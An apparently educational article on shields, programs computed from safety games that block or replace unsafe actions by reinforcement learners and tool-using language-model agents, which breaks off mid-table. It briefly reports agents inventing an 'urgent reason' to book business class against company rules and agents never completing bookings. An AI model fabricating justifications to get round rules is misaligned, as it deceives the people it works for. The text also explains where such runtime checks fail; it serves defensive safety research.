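# Shields from safety games: blocking unsafe actions by reinforcement learners and language-model agents

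## What is a shield, and why is safety treated as a game?

A shield is a program that stands between an agent and its environment and checks every action the agent proposes. It allows an action if the system can still stay safe afterward, and otherwise blocks or replaces it. The agent might be a controller that learns by trial and error to fly a delivery drone, or a language model that books business trips. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets responses from, such as wind and other aircraft for the drone, or booking software for the language model.

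*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents, and *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models that operate software tools. For learning agents, a designer computes the shield in advance from a set of safety rules and a rough model of how the environment may behave. The computation does not depend on how the agent chooses the actions it proposes.

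### A car and a cliff

A shield is computed in advance because a program that only checks each action as it comes may step in too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

Suppose the car moves along a line of cells, covering as many cells per second as its speed, and braking lowers the speed by one before the next move. A car at speed 3 that brakes at once moves 2 cells, then 1, then stops, so it needs 3 cells of ground ahead. If it has 5 cells and the driver holds the speed for one move, the car is still on solid ground with 2 cells left, so a checker that looks one step ahead allows the move. But from there the car goes over the edge whatever the driver does. A checker that looks two steps ahead would also allow the move, because a car that then brakes moves 2 cells,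 to the very edge, and falls only on the move after that. Looking three steps ahead would prevent this fall but may not be enough for a faster car, because a car at speed v needs v − 1 moves and v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop.

Stopping distance also depends on the road. Suppose ice can add one cell of sliding to any braking step that leaves the car moving. Braking from speed 3 may then take 3 + 2 = 5 cells. Because the slide is unpredictable, a shield that guarantees safety has to assume it will happen every time. The shield must therefore make the car brake when 5 cells are left, since with only 4 left it can no longer guarantee safety, though the car may well stop in time.

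A shield should also allow harmless actions. Alechina and Logan illustrate this with the same cliff in their lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*. The shield should prevent the driver from continuing in the same direction but still allow stopping or turning away.

### Safety properties, and duties that are something else

"Safe" has a narrower, technical meaning here than in everyday use. A trace is the step-by-step record of what the environment and the system did during a run, which may never end. A property is the set of traces that count as acceptable. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) calls a property a safety property if every trace outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an acceptable trace. By the end of that beginning, something bad has happened that nothing later can repair. For example, "the water in the tank never falls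 below one litre" is a safety property. So is "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", although checking it requires some memory of earlier steps.

By contrast, no finite record can prove a violation of a rule that something must eventually happen. If every request must eventually be answered, the answer may still come however long a request has waited. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one for which every finite beginning has at least one acceptable continuation. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, had already distinguished invariance, which holds throughout a run, from eventuality. He had in mind operating systems, which do not normally halt. Adding a deadline turns an eventuality rule into a safety property. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a late drone breaks it at a definite moment.

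The distinction limits what a shield for safety properties can do. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, company rules forbid booking before a distance check and flying on routes under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops obeys both rules but books nothing. Booking is a duty, which they call an *open duty* until the agent fulfils it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in principle a designer can always split a mixed requirement and give the safety part to a shield.

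Designers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). It starts from plain statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the valve is open", and adds operators for time: X for "at the next step", G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". In the notation of Alechina and Logan the valve rule becomes

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The formula means that at every step, if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it is also open at the two steps after that. With one step per second, the valve therefore stays open for at least three seconds. A formula that uses only X and G, with "not" applied only to the plain statements, always describes a safety property. The operator F introduces duties, which are things that must eventually happen.

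To check such a rule during a run, a program needs a compact memory of what has happened so far. A safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time, provides this memory. A trace satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton visits only safe states. Bloem and colleagues give a small example for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads may never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. Three safe states are enough, one for highway green, one for farm road green and one for both red. Any forbidden combination or switch leads to an error state. The current state holds everything about the past that the three rules depend on, however long the crossing has been running.

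### Learners and language models

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state, chooses an action, and receives a new observation and a numerical reward. Over many rounds it looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities for the next state given each state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start, so it has to learn what actions do by trying them, and some may be unsafe. Penalizing unsafe actions helps, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) points out that a penalty does not guarantee safety, even when the agent acts on the best knowledge it has.

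A tool-using language-model agent runs in a similar loop, with text in place of sensor readings. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program with certain arguments, such as "book a flight from Toronto to Chicago in economy class". The program runs, its output goes back to the model, and the model writes the next call, until it marks the task as done. Anand and colleagues observed such agents inventing an "urgent reason" so they could book business class, or never booking anything.

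### The environment as opponent

The designer of a shield knows the rules but does not know what the environment will do next. Computer scientists therefore treat the situation as a game between the system, meaning the agent together with its shield, and the environment. In the version that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the environment first chooses an input, the system answers with an output, and the two choices together determine the next state of the game. In other versions the system moves first, which suits the car, because the driver brakes before the ice affects whether the car slides. A play of the game goes on forever. In a safety game, the system wins if the play never leaves a given set of safe states, and the environment wins as soon as it does.

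A strategy for the system is a rule that picks an output for each game state and input. The strategy is winning if following it guarantees that the system wins, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of all states from which a winning strategy exists. With ice on the road, the state "5 cells left, speed 3" is in the winning region and "4 cells left, speed 3" is not, even though the car is on firm ground in both. The shield allows an action if every possible response from the environment keeps the game in the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so the shield always has a safe action to offer. A backward search from the unsafe states finds the region.

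The game treats the environment as an opponent so that the shield covers all cases at once, without assuming that ice is hostile or requiring the designer to estimate how likely each case is. Könighofer and colleagues turn an MDP into a game by deleting the probabilities and letting the environment player pick any possible outcome. The result is an environment model, a finite description of which responses can follow which actions. The model can be coarse, but it must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do. A road model without ice would wrongly put the car with 4 cells left inside the winning region, so the shield would treat an unsafe state as safe.

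The drawback of worst-case reasoning is that a one-in-a-million event counts as much as an everyday one. Other aircraft that behave very irregularly might hit a drone whatever it does. The winning region can then be empty, which means that no shield with an absolute guarantee exists. As a practical solution, Könighofer and colleagues describe weakening the requirement, for instance by bringing the probabilities back and blocking only actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

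### Why not verify the agent, or build a correct one?

Before shields, formal methods had two ways to deal with unsafe systems. Model checking proves that a finished design obeys a rule in every possible run. Reactive synthesis generates a design from a specification, so that the design is correct by construction. Bloem and colleagues argued in 2015 that both often fail on real hardware. Proofs about a complex design may take too much computation. Synthesis also scales poorly, and it needs a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself.

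A real traffic-light controller may coordinate with neighbouring lights, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust to the time of day and the weather. Verifying all that code may be hopeless. The shield needs only the three rules above, and the controller can still do everything it was designed to do as long as it does not break them. Bloem and colleagues add two practical arguments for shields. First, hardware makers buy components from other firms without getting the source code, so they cannot model-check them, but they can put a shield on the output. Second, a certifying body could examine the small shield, or the procedure that generates it, instead of the whole design, and would not have to start again after every design change.

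Shielding a learning agent differs from shielding hardware in two ways. First, Bloem and colleagues assumed engineers who already believe in good faith that their design obeys the rules and who want certainty, so the shield would seldom have to act. Engineers have no reason to believe that a reinforcement learner obeys the rules at the start of training. Its shield will intervene often, which raises the question of how the interventions affect learning. The guarantee still holds, because it never depended on the design behaving well. Second, the traffic rules are about the controller's own outputs, which a shield can overwrite directly, whereas a car's position depends on physics as well as on the driver. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore need an environment model in addition to the rules.

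That model can leave out details that don't affect safety. For a drone that must not hit buildings, the designer can drop the air temperature and the delivery address. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents the software tool TempestPy, makes this pruning the first step in constructing a shield. The size of the neural network that flies the drone doesn't affect how much computation the construction takes.

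The case against verification is even stronger for language models, most of which are neural networks called transformers. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that even very basic questions about an idealised transformer, such as whether it accepts any input, are EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed to answer them grows exponentially with the size of the network's description. Verifying a particular property of a particular network may still be possible, but few have tried. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) cites only two exceptions to the general lack of work on transformers, both about robustness. A shield for a tool-using agent avoids this difficulty because it works on the tool calls and doesn't need to analyse the network that generated them.

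### An older theory of permission

Control engineers had worked out much of this by the late 1980s. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied systems that move from event to event, such as factory lines and communication protocols, under a *supervisor* that can forbid only some events. For example, it can prevent a machine from starting a job, which is a controllable event, but not from breaking down, which is an uncontrollable one. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989), gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The two animals must never meet, it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms, and within these limits they should have as much freedom as possible.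 The computed supervisor needs only two states. When either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in.

Uncontrollable events correspond to the environment's moves in a safety game. Ramadge and Wonham call a behaviour controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it, just as no move of the environment can lead out of the winning region while the system plays well. They also proved that any given set of legal behaviours contains a largest controllable one, an early form of the idea that a shield should be maximally permissive. Besides safety, their theory requires that finishing the task always remain possible, though the task need not actually be finished. The cat may wander forever as long as it can still get home.

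Researchers in supervisory control and reactive synthesis worked largely apart for decades. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) formally translated the basic supervisory problem into a synthesis problem. One of its examples is a coffee machine with two recipes. After the first grinding step, the supervisor permits both more grinding and brewing, and the machine picks one. The model doesn't specify how it picks. In a shielded system, the learner or the language model makes that choice.

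## How is a shield computed?

Alshiekh and colleagues start from two finite machines, one that tracks the safety rules and one that tracks what the environment can do. They combine the two into a game, find its winning region and use that region to determine which actions are safe. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The agent controls only the valve and should learn to save energy, but the designer does not know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

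The designer does know the safety rules. The level, in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must also keep the new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear. In LTL, the specification uses "and" to join three new formulas with the valve rule shown earlier, which comes last:

G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
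G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

### One machine for the rules, one for the environment

The safety automaton has a set Q of states, a set F of safe states and a transition function δ. When it reads an environment observation l and an agent action a, it moves from its current state q to δ(q, (l, a)). For the valve rules, it needs six safe states to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two, or three or more. Switching the valve after only one or two seconds leads to an error state. The rules about the level need no memory, because a single reading is enough to check them. A designer who starts from an LTL formula can generate the automaton with a known algorithm, for which Alshiekh and colleagues cite Kupferman and Vardi (2001).

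The environment model is an automaton of the same kind, with states Q_M and safe states F_M. The real environment may have infinitely many states, so an observer function maps each of them to a label from a finite set L, such as the water level in whole litres. Each input to the model is a label paired with an action. The model is correct if no real run takes it out of F_M. It enters its error state when something happens that it does not allow. For example, if the valve is closed at 50 litres, the next reading can be 49 or 50, and a reading of 51 sends the model to its error state.

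### The product game

The game runs both machines side by side. A game state g = (q, m) consists of a state q of the rule automaton and a state m of the environment model. In each turn the environment player chooses an observation l, the system answers with an action a, and both machines move:

δ((q, m), l, a) = (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(m, (l, a))).

The system has to keep the game inside the set

F_g = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

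In words, a game state is safe if no rule has been broken or if the environment has departed from the model. The second condition gives the system a win even if the tank then overflows. It is needed because the environment player can choose any label in any turn. Without it, the environment could choose a level of 100 litres when the tank is half empty, and no valve setting could prevent that. The environment would then win from every state, and no shield would exist for any rule about the level. Alshiekh and colleagues count departures as wins, so the system has to play correctly only in environments that fit the model. If the real tank departs from the model, the model was wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

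A single *paradise state*, from which the system always wins, replaces all departures, and a single error state replaces all violations of the rules. The tank game then has 602 states, which would match six valve states times 100 water levels, plus the two merged states.

### Finding the winning region

Some states in F_g are safe now but already lost, like the car that is still on firm ground but can no longer stop. The algorithm removes them in rounds:

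```
W ← F_g
repeat
    W_old ← W
    for each state g in W_old:
        if there is an observation l such that
           δ(g, l, a) is outside W_old for every action a:
               remove g from W
until W = W_old
return W
```

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the rounds with a drone that flies north or east over a grid while a south-west wind blows. In a cell next to a building, the wind can turn either move into a collision, so the first round removes that cell. The second and third rounds remove cells from which the wind can force a collision in two or three moves.

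The loop must end because the game has finitely many states and every round except the last removes at least one. When it ends, W is a fixed point, meaning that another round would not change it. Two short arguments show that W is exactly the winning region.

First, the system cannot win from any state that the loop has removed. If the loop removes a state in round 1, then after some observation every action leads to an unsafe state. If it removes a state in round k, then after some observation every action leads to a state that is unsafe or was removed in an earlier round. The environment can therefore force a violation within k turns.

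Second, the system can win from every state that is left. No state in the final W meets the condition for removal, so for every g in W and every observation l, some action a leads to a state δ(g, l, a) in W. If the system always picks such an action, the game stays in W forever, and W contains only safe states.

### Why the shield never runs out of safe actions

The shield keeps track of the current game state g. When it sees the observation l, it offers the agent the set

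Safe(g, l) = { a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W },

where A is the set of all actions. The second argument above also proves that this set is never empty. Suppose the starting state is in W. Then the first set contains at least one action, and whichever action the agent picks from it leads to another state in W, where the same holds again. By induction, the agent always has a safe action, however long the run lasts. The rule automaton can reach its error state only after the model has reached its own. If the starting state is outside W, no shield exists for this combination of rules and model.

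The set of allowed actions leaves out only those after which an environment that fits the model could force a violation, and in that sense the shield interferes as little as possible. During the run, the shield only updates g and looks up the allowed actions. TempestPy, the tool from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, automates these steps. It takes a generated model and a safety property, computes the risk of every action in every state, and gives the learner a yes or no for each action. If the designer sets the acceptable risk to zero, TempestPy computes a worst-case shield.

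### The water tank by hand

The calculation is easier to do by hand if the valve moves first and the water responds. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 litre if it is closed. At the start, W contains all 594 combinations of the six valve states and the levels 1 to 99.

In round 1, the algorithm removes levels 98 and 99 for a valve that has been open for one or two seconds, because the valve has to stay open and the level may rise by 2. It also removes level 1 for a valve that has been closed for one or two seconds, because the valve has to stay closed and the tank might run too low. After three seconds the agent can switch the valve, closing it at 98 or 99 litres or opening it at 1 litre, so the algorithm keeps these states.

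Round 2 removes the states in which the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96 or 97 litres. A second later, the level may be 98 or 99 litres with the valve open for two seconds, and round 1 removed those states. Similarly, round 2 removes the state in which the valve has been closed for one second and the level is 2 litres. Round 3 removes nothing more.

| How long the valve has had its setting | Levels in the winning region | Open in the next second? | Closed in the next second? |
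|---|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 1–95 | yes | no |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1–97 | yes | no |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | up to 97 | from 4 |
| Closed for 1 second | 3–99 | no | yes |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 2–99 | no | yes |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | up to 93 | from 2 |

The two limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report appear in the third and sixth rows. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres because an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds, in which the tank can gain 3 × 2 = 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres could reach 99. It blocks closing the valve below 4 litres because a closed valve stays closed for three seconds, in which the tank can lose 3 × 1 = 3 litres, so a tank at 4 litres could fall to 1. Both limits follow from the rules and the possible flows, and the designer did not have to write them into the rules.

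The table also illustrates the proof. When the valve has been closed for three seconds, the agent may open it at 93 litres or below and may keep it closed at 2 litres or above, so at least one action is available at every level. The agent has to open the valve at 1 litre and keep it closed at 94 litres or above.

Only 9 of the 594 states are lost, which is consistent with what Alshiekh and colleagues observe, that the system wins from most states of the game but not from a few. As with the car on ice, a blocked action would not always have ended badly. If the agent closed the valve at 3 litres and nobody drew water, the level would stay at 3 litres.

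Stricter rules can leave no winning states. If the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds, opening it could add 100 litres, and no level would be low enough for that. Keeping it closed forever would run the tank dry, so the loop would remove every state.

### What the computation costs

The loop above checks all remaining states again in every round, which wastes time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a search backward from the unsafe states that takes time linear in the size of the game graph. One way to do this is to store, for each state and observation, the number of actions that still lead into W. When the program removes a state from W, it subtracts one from the corresponding count for each transition into that state. It removes a state as soon as one of that state's counts reaches zero. This way, the program handles each transition only once.

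On a desktop computer, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank shield in less than a second. Computing a shield took 2 seconds for a robot in a 9-by-9 grid world with walls and bombs, and also 2 seconds for a simulated car that has to avoid walls.

Linear time helps only while the graph is small, and the graph can become enormous for two reasons. The first is the translation from LTL. Suppose staff lock a vault once, with a code of n binary digits, and this code must differ from every code typed before. An LTL formula whose length grows roughly with the square of n can express this rule. But the automaton needs a different state for each set of codes that may already have been typed. There are 2ⁿ possible codes, and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) such sets, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.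 Many practical rules need far fewer states. The valve rules need only six safe states, and a rule that restricts each step separately, such as "never touch a wall", needs only one.

The second reason is the size of the environment model, because each added component multiplies the number of states. Two tanks that share a water main have 594² = 352,836 combinations of valve states and levels, and three have about 210 million. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. One response is to split the model into submodels that share information about their states and actions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does this for agents that see only part of the environment's state, and computes the shield for all the submodels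 in parallel.

### Working with whole sets of states

Another response is symbolic solving, in which the program describes a set of states by a formula over yes-or-no variables instead of listing the states one by one. If seven binary digits encode the water level, for instance, the 64 levels from 0 to 63 become the single statement "the first digit is 0". Programs usually store such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that share repeated parts of a formula. Each round of the loop then becomes a few operations on diagrams, and the computation it needs depends on the size of the diagrams instead of the number of states. The diagrams can still become very large when a set has little regular structure.

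Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, used this technique for a mobile robot that must not hit obstacles. The robot's position and heading are real numbers, so they first had to make the game finite. They cut the space of positions and headings into a grid of cells. For each cell and each steering command, the model lists every cell in which the robot might end up, given all its possible starting points in the cell and all disturbances. The loop repeatedly applies the operator

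CPre(S) = { x : there is a command u with f(x, u) ⊆ S },

where f(x, u) is the set of cells that the robot may reach from cell x with command u. This is the removal test from above for a game in which the system moves first.

The grid makes the robot's motion look less predictable than it is. A shield for the grid is therefore safe for the real robot, provided the equations of motion are right, but it may block some harmless commands. With a finer grid, the shield blocks fewer harmless commands but takes longer to compute. With the coarsest of three grids, Corsi and colleagues needed 2 minutes 12 seconds to build the model and 1 minute to compute the shields. With the finest grid, which has about four times as many cells, the two steps took 9 minutes 35 seconds and 9 minutes 25 seconds.

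### Rules that become known only during the run

In work by Corsi and colleagues, a robot moves through unknown territory and sees only the obstacles in a square around it, so the rule "do not hit these obstacles" changes as it drives. Even the coarsest grid divides this square into 20 × 20 = 400 positions, each of which may hold an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. Solving a new game at every step is possible but slow.

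Their *dynamic shield* is computed partly in advance and partly during the run. In advance, they compute one shield for each possible position of a single obstacle. During the run, the program takes the shields for the obstacles now in view and allows only the commands that all of them allow. This can leave the robot without a command, for example when one obstacle forces it to turn left and another forces it to turn right. The program therefore treats states with no allowed command as unsafe and runs the fixed-point loop again to remove every state from which the robot could be forced into one of them.

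Corsi and colleagues prove that any controller that never gets stuck and avoids all the obstacles uses only commands in the intersection, so starting from the intersection excludes no such controller. The second run of the loop is much faster than a fresh start because the time for each round grows with the number of transitions, and the single shields have already removed many of them. The loop also tends to need fewer rounds.

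A new view may reveal an obstacle that the old shield did not account for. The program therefore treats the edge of the visible square as a barrier that the robot must not touch, so each shield keeps the robot inside an area it has already seen. If the shield for the next view offers no safe command from the robot's current position, the program keeps using the old shield until a new one does. The proof that switching between shields this way is safe assumes that obstacles do not move.

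In 70 random navigation tasks for each grid, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. That is still slow for this robot, whose model advances in steps of a tenth of a second. Sometimes the robot stayed safe but made no progress.

### Rules about numbers

A grid cuts every quantity into pieces of equal size, whether or not the rules distinguish between them. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) bases the cuts on the rules instead. LTL modulo theories extends LTL with basic statements about numbers or other data, such as "y ≤ x". In the paper's example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with a whole number y. If x is below 10, y must be above 9 at the next step; otherwise, y must be at most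 x at the same step.

The numbers x and y can take infinitely many values, so the game has infinitely many moves. But the rules contain only two statements that depend on the agent's answer, "y > 9" and "y ≤ x". All that matters about a given x, besides whether it is below 10, is which combinations of true and false the agent can still bring about:

- For x ≥ 10, the agent can make both statements true, or only one of them, but it cannot make both false.
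- For x = 9, exactly one of the statements is true, whatever y is.
- For x ≤ 8, the agent can make either statement true or both false, but it cannot make both true.

Infinitely many inputs thus fall into three classes. Rodríguez and colleagues replace each numerical statement with a yes-or-no variable and let the environment choose a class instead of a number, a step they call *Boolean abstraction*. The result is an ordinary LTL specification, and the system can win the new game exactly when it could win the old one. A standard program can then compute the winning region.

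During the run, the shield finds the class of x and works out which statements the agent's y makes true. If the winning region allows this combination, the shield leaves y unchanged. Otherwise it picks an allowed combination and uses a solver for arithmetic formulas to find a number that fits. Suppose x was 5 at the last step and is 10 now, and the agent proposes 11. Because x was 5, y must be above 9, and because x is now 10, y must be at most 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only number that meets both conditions.

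The designer can save computing time by dropping classes of inputs that no clever opponent would choose. Every x up to 8 leaves the agent more options than x = 9 does, so the program can treat these inputs as if they were 9. The shield remains safe but becomes stricter. When x = 0, it may reject the answer y = 2, which breaks no rule, because it treats x as 9, and no y makes both statements false when x is 9. The method works only for theories in which an algorithm can decide the formulas that the abstraction produces, such as whole-number arithmetic with addition and comparison.

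Rodríguez and colleagues measured how long a finished shield takes to make each decision, using 13 specifications from a 2019 study by Wu and colleagues. The method in that study handles only linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The yes-or-no part of each decision took 0.21 microseconds on average, compared with 0.47 for the older method, and finding the final number took 0.157 milliseconds, compared with 0.557.

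These times are tiny, but they can add up for an agent that makes decisions quickly. In a longer preprint of the same paper, Rodríguez and colleagues also tested the shield on trained agents in a grid world with noisy, continuous positions. With the shield, ten agents that had collided in 1 to 6 percent of their runs had no collisions, and none of them reached its target less often. However, the running time roughly tripled.

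### Computing only what lies just ahead

The methods described so far solve a whole game, at least for the area the agent can see. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the shield during the run and only for states that the agent can reach soon. They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and must keep it from hitting itself or the other snake. A snake can change direction only at crossings, so the program has time to compute the shield for the next crossing while the snake moves along a corridor.

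The program first builds a small MDP of everything that can happen up to that crossing and for h more steps, using a model of how likely the other snake is to take each turn. A model checker then computes the risk of each corridor, meaning the lowest probability of a collision within this horizon if the snake enters the corridor and plays as safely as possible afterward. The shield allows a corridor if

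δ × (risk of this corridor) ≤ (risk of the safest corridor),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.5, the snake may enter corridors that are up to twice as risky as the safest one. If one corridor carries no risk at all, the shield allows only corridors without risk. It never blocks the safest corridor, so the snake always has a choice, though even the safest corridor may be dangerous.

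Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these computations for each horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second and the slowest took about 3 seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon because more crossings come within reach, and near 30 steps the slowest computations took minutes. Longer snakes made little difference to the time, although they greatly increase the number of possible positions in the game. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a similar game that took about 6 hours to compute in advance for all states, with a horizon of only 10 steps.

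The online shield gains speed but gives a weaker guarantee than a safety game, because it covers a limited number of steps and relies on estimated probabilities. Like the checker that looks only a few steps ahead of the car, it can let the agent into a situation where every option is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The computation is also not guaranteed to finish in time, so the method suits only agents that can safely wait for the answer.

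## What can a shield do about an unsafe proposal?

A solved safety game shows which proposals are unsafe but doesn't determine how the shield should respond to them. The shield can end the run, hold the action back, give the agent a list of safe actions beforehand, replace the unsafe action with another, or refuse it and ask for a new proposal. These options differ in which rules they can enforce and what they require of the agent and its environment.

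### Halting the run

The simplest response is to end the run. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which could prevent leaks. An automaton with two states can enforce this rule. It enters its second state when the program reads a file, and that state has no transition for sending, so the monitor terminates the program if it then tries to send a message.

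Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes only one run, and only the steps taken so far. Since the program might stop at any moment, the monitor cannot allow a violation on the chance that later steps will repair it, and if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. A monitor can therefore block every action by a seller except delivery once a customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who does nothing takes no action that the monitor could halt.

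A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose a rule limits the wait for a shared resource to 60 seconds. A longer wait breaks the rule at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't prevent this, because time keeps passing. Halting would work if the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps. Halting also fails to stop a moving car, which keeps rolling after a monitor shuts down its computer.

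### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor can do more if it edits the run instead of ending it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analysed *edit automata*, which can suppress an action while the program continues and insert actions the program did not propose. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves runs that already obey the rule.

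Edit automata can meet both requirements for some rules that are not safety properties. One such rule is that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor suppresses each action but behaves toward the program as if the action had taken effect. When the program performs the audit, the monitor releases all the suppressed actions in their original order. The monitor does not make the program perform the audit. If the program never does, no action takes effect, and an empty run obeys the rule.

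This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. For these, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable, so during an acceptable run the monitor always gets another chance to release what it has held back. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, but the rule that every opened file must eventually be closed is not one if there are two or more files. A program can open files 1 and 2, then forever alternate between closing and reopening file 1 and closing and reopening file 2. Every opened file is eventually closed, but at least one file is always open, so the monitor can never release anything.

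To suppress an action, the monitor must also make it look to the program as if the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue. No reply comes if the monitor holds the email back, and the monitor cannot undo the email once it is sent. Actions that depend on timing cause similar problems. For hardware, Bloem and colleagues rule out halting, editing and buffering altogether, because a circuit must deliver an output at every time step. Their shield cannot add or remove steps, so it can only change the output within the same step.

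### Offering a list or replacing the action

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield in the loop between agent and environment. A preemptive shield sits before the agent and gives it the set Safe(g, l) to choose from, where g is the current game state and l the latest observation. A post-posed shield sits after the agent. It receives the proposed action a and sends the environment

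- a, if δ(g, l, a) is in W,
- otherwise a′, a fixed action with δ(g, l, a′) in W.

It then updates g with the action that it actually sent, which may differ from the one the agent proposed.

Both designs give the same guarantee, because only actions from Safe(g, l) reach the environment, but they differ in what the agent must be able to do. A preemptive shield needs an agent that can restrict its choice to a list, such as a learner that compares scores for its actions or a person who picks a drone's next waypoint from a menu. With a language model, software can get a similar effect by masking the tokens that would lead to a forbidden call. A post-posed shield also works with an agent whose policy is already fixed, even if its developers never planned for a shield.

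The replacement action a′ may have little to do with what the agent was trying to achieve. A robot that proposes to go north into a wall might be better off going east, but the shield has no information about that and may send it south. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit actions ranked by preference. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and picks one from outside it only if every ranked action is unsafe. A ranking of length one gives the ordinary post-posed shield. In a 15 by 9 grid world with a moving opponent, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the best path.

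### Refusing and asking again

The shield can also refuse the action and tell the agent, leaving the agent to choose a substitute. Schneider considered this option too. If the monitor can still halt the program, notifying it does not make more rules enforceable. A monitor that can only notify enforces fewer rules, because some runs reach a point where no next step is acceptable. A shield that solves a safety game never reaches such a point, since Safe(g, l) always contains at least one action, but the agent may need several attempts to find one.

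Whether these attempts are harmless depends on what the environment does in the meantime. If it waits, the game stays in the same winning state, and the shield can refuse as often as necessary. If the environment keeps moving, a refusal is itself a move in the game, namely the action "do nothing". It is safe only if

δ(g, l, do nothing) ∈ W.

The water tank has cases of both kinds. Suppose the valve has been closed for at least three seconds, the level is 95 litres and the agent proposes to open the valve. A refusal keeps the valve closed, which is safe. Now suppose the valve has been open for at least three seconds, the level is 98 litres and the agent proposes to keep it open. A refusal leaves the valve open, and a second later the tank may hold 100 litres, so the shield has to close the valve itself.

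A designer can combine refusal and replacement. The shield refuses an unsafe action if doing nothing leads to a winning state, and otherwise replaces the action with a safe one. The shield repeats this check at every step, so an agent that keeps proposing unsafe actions cannot reach an unsafe state through inaction.

Software environments often stay unchanged until the agent acts, but not always. If an agent has scheduled a payment that goes out at noon unless someone cancels it, refusing every call until noon has the same result as approving the payment.

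Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured what refusal achieves where the environment does wait. Language-model agents worked through procurement projects in conversation, while a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and had others redone. A typical mistake was to carry out a finished step again because the user had merely mentioned it. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of giving the agent the state of the project. The figures are for the open model Qwen3-235B without reasoning before each turn:

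| What the agent gets | Episodes with strict success |
|---|---|
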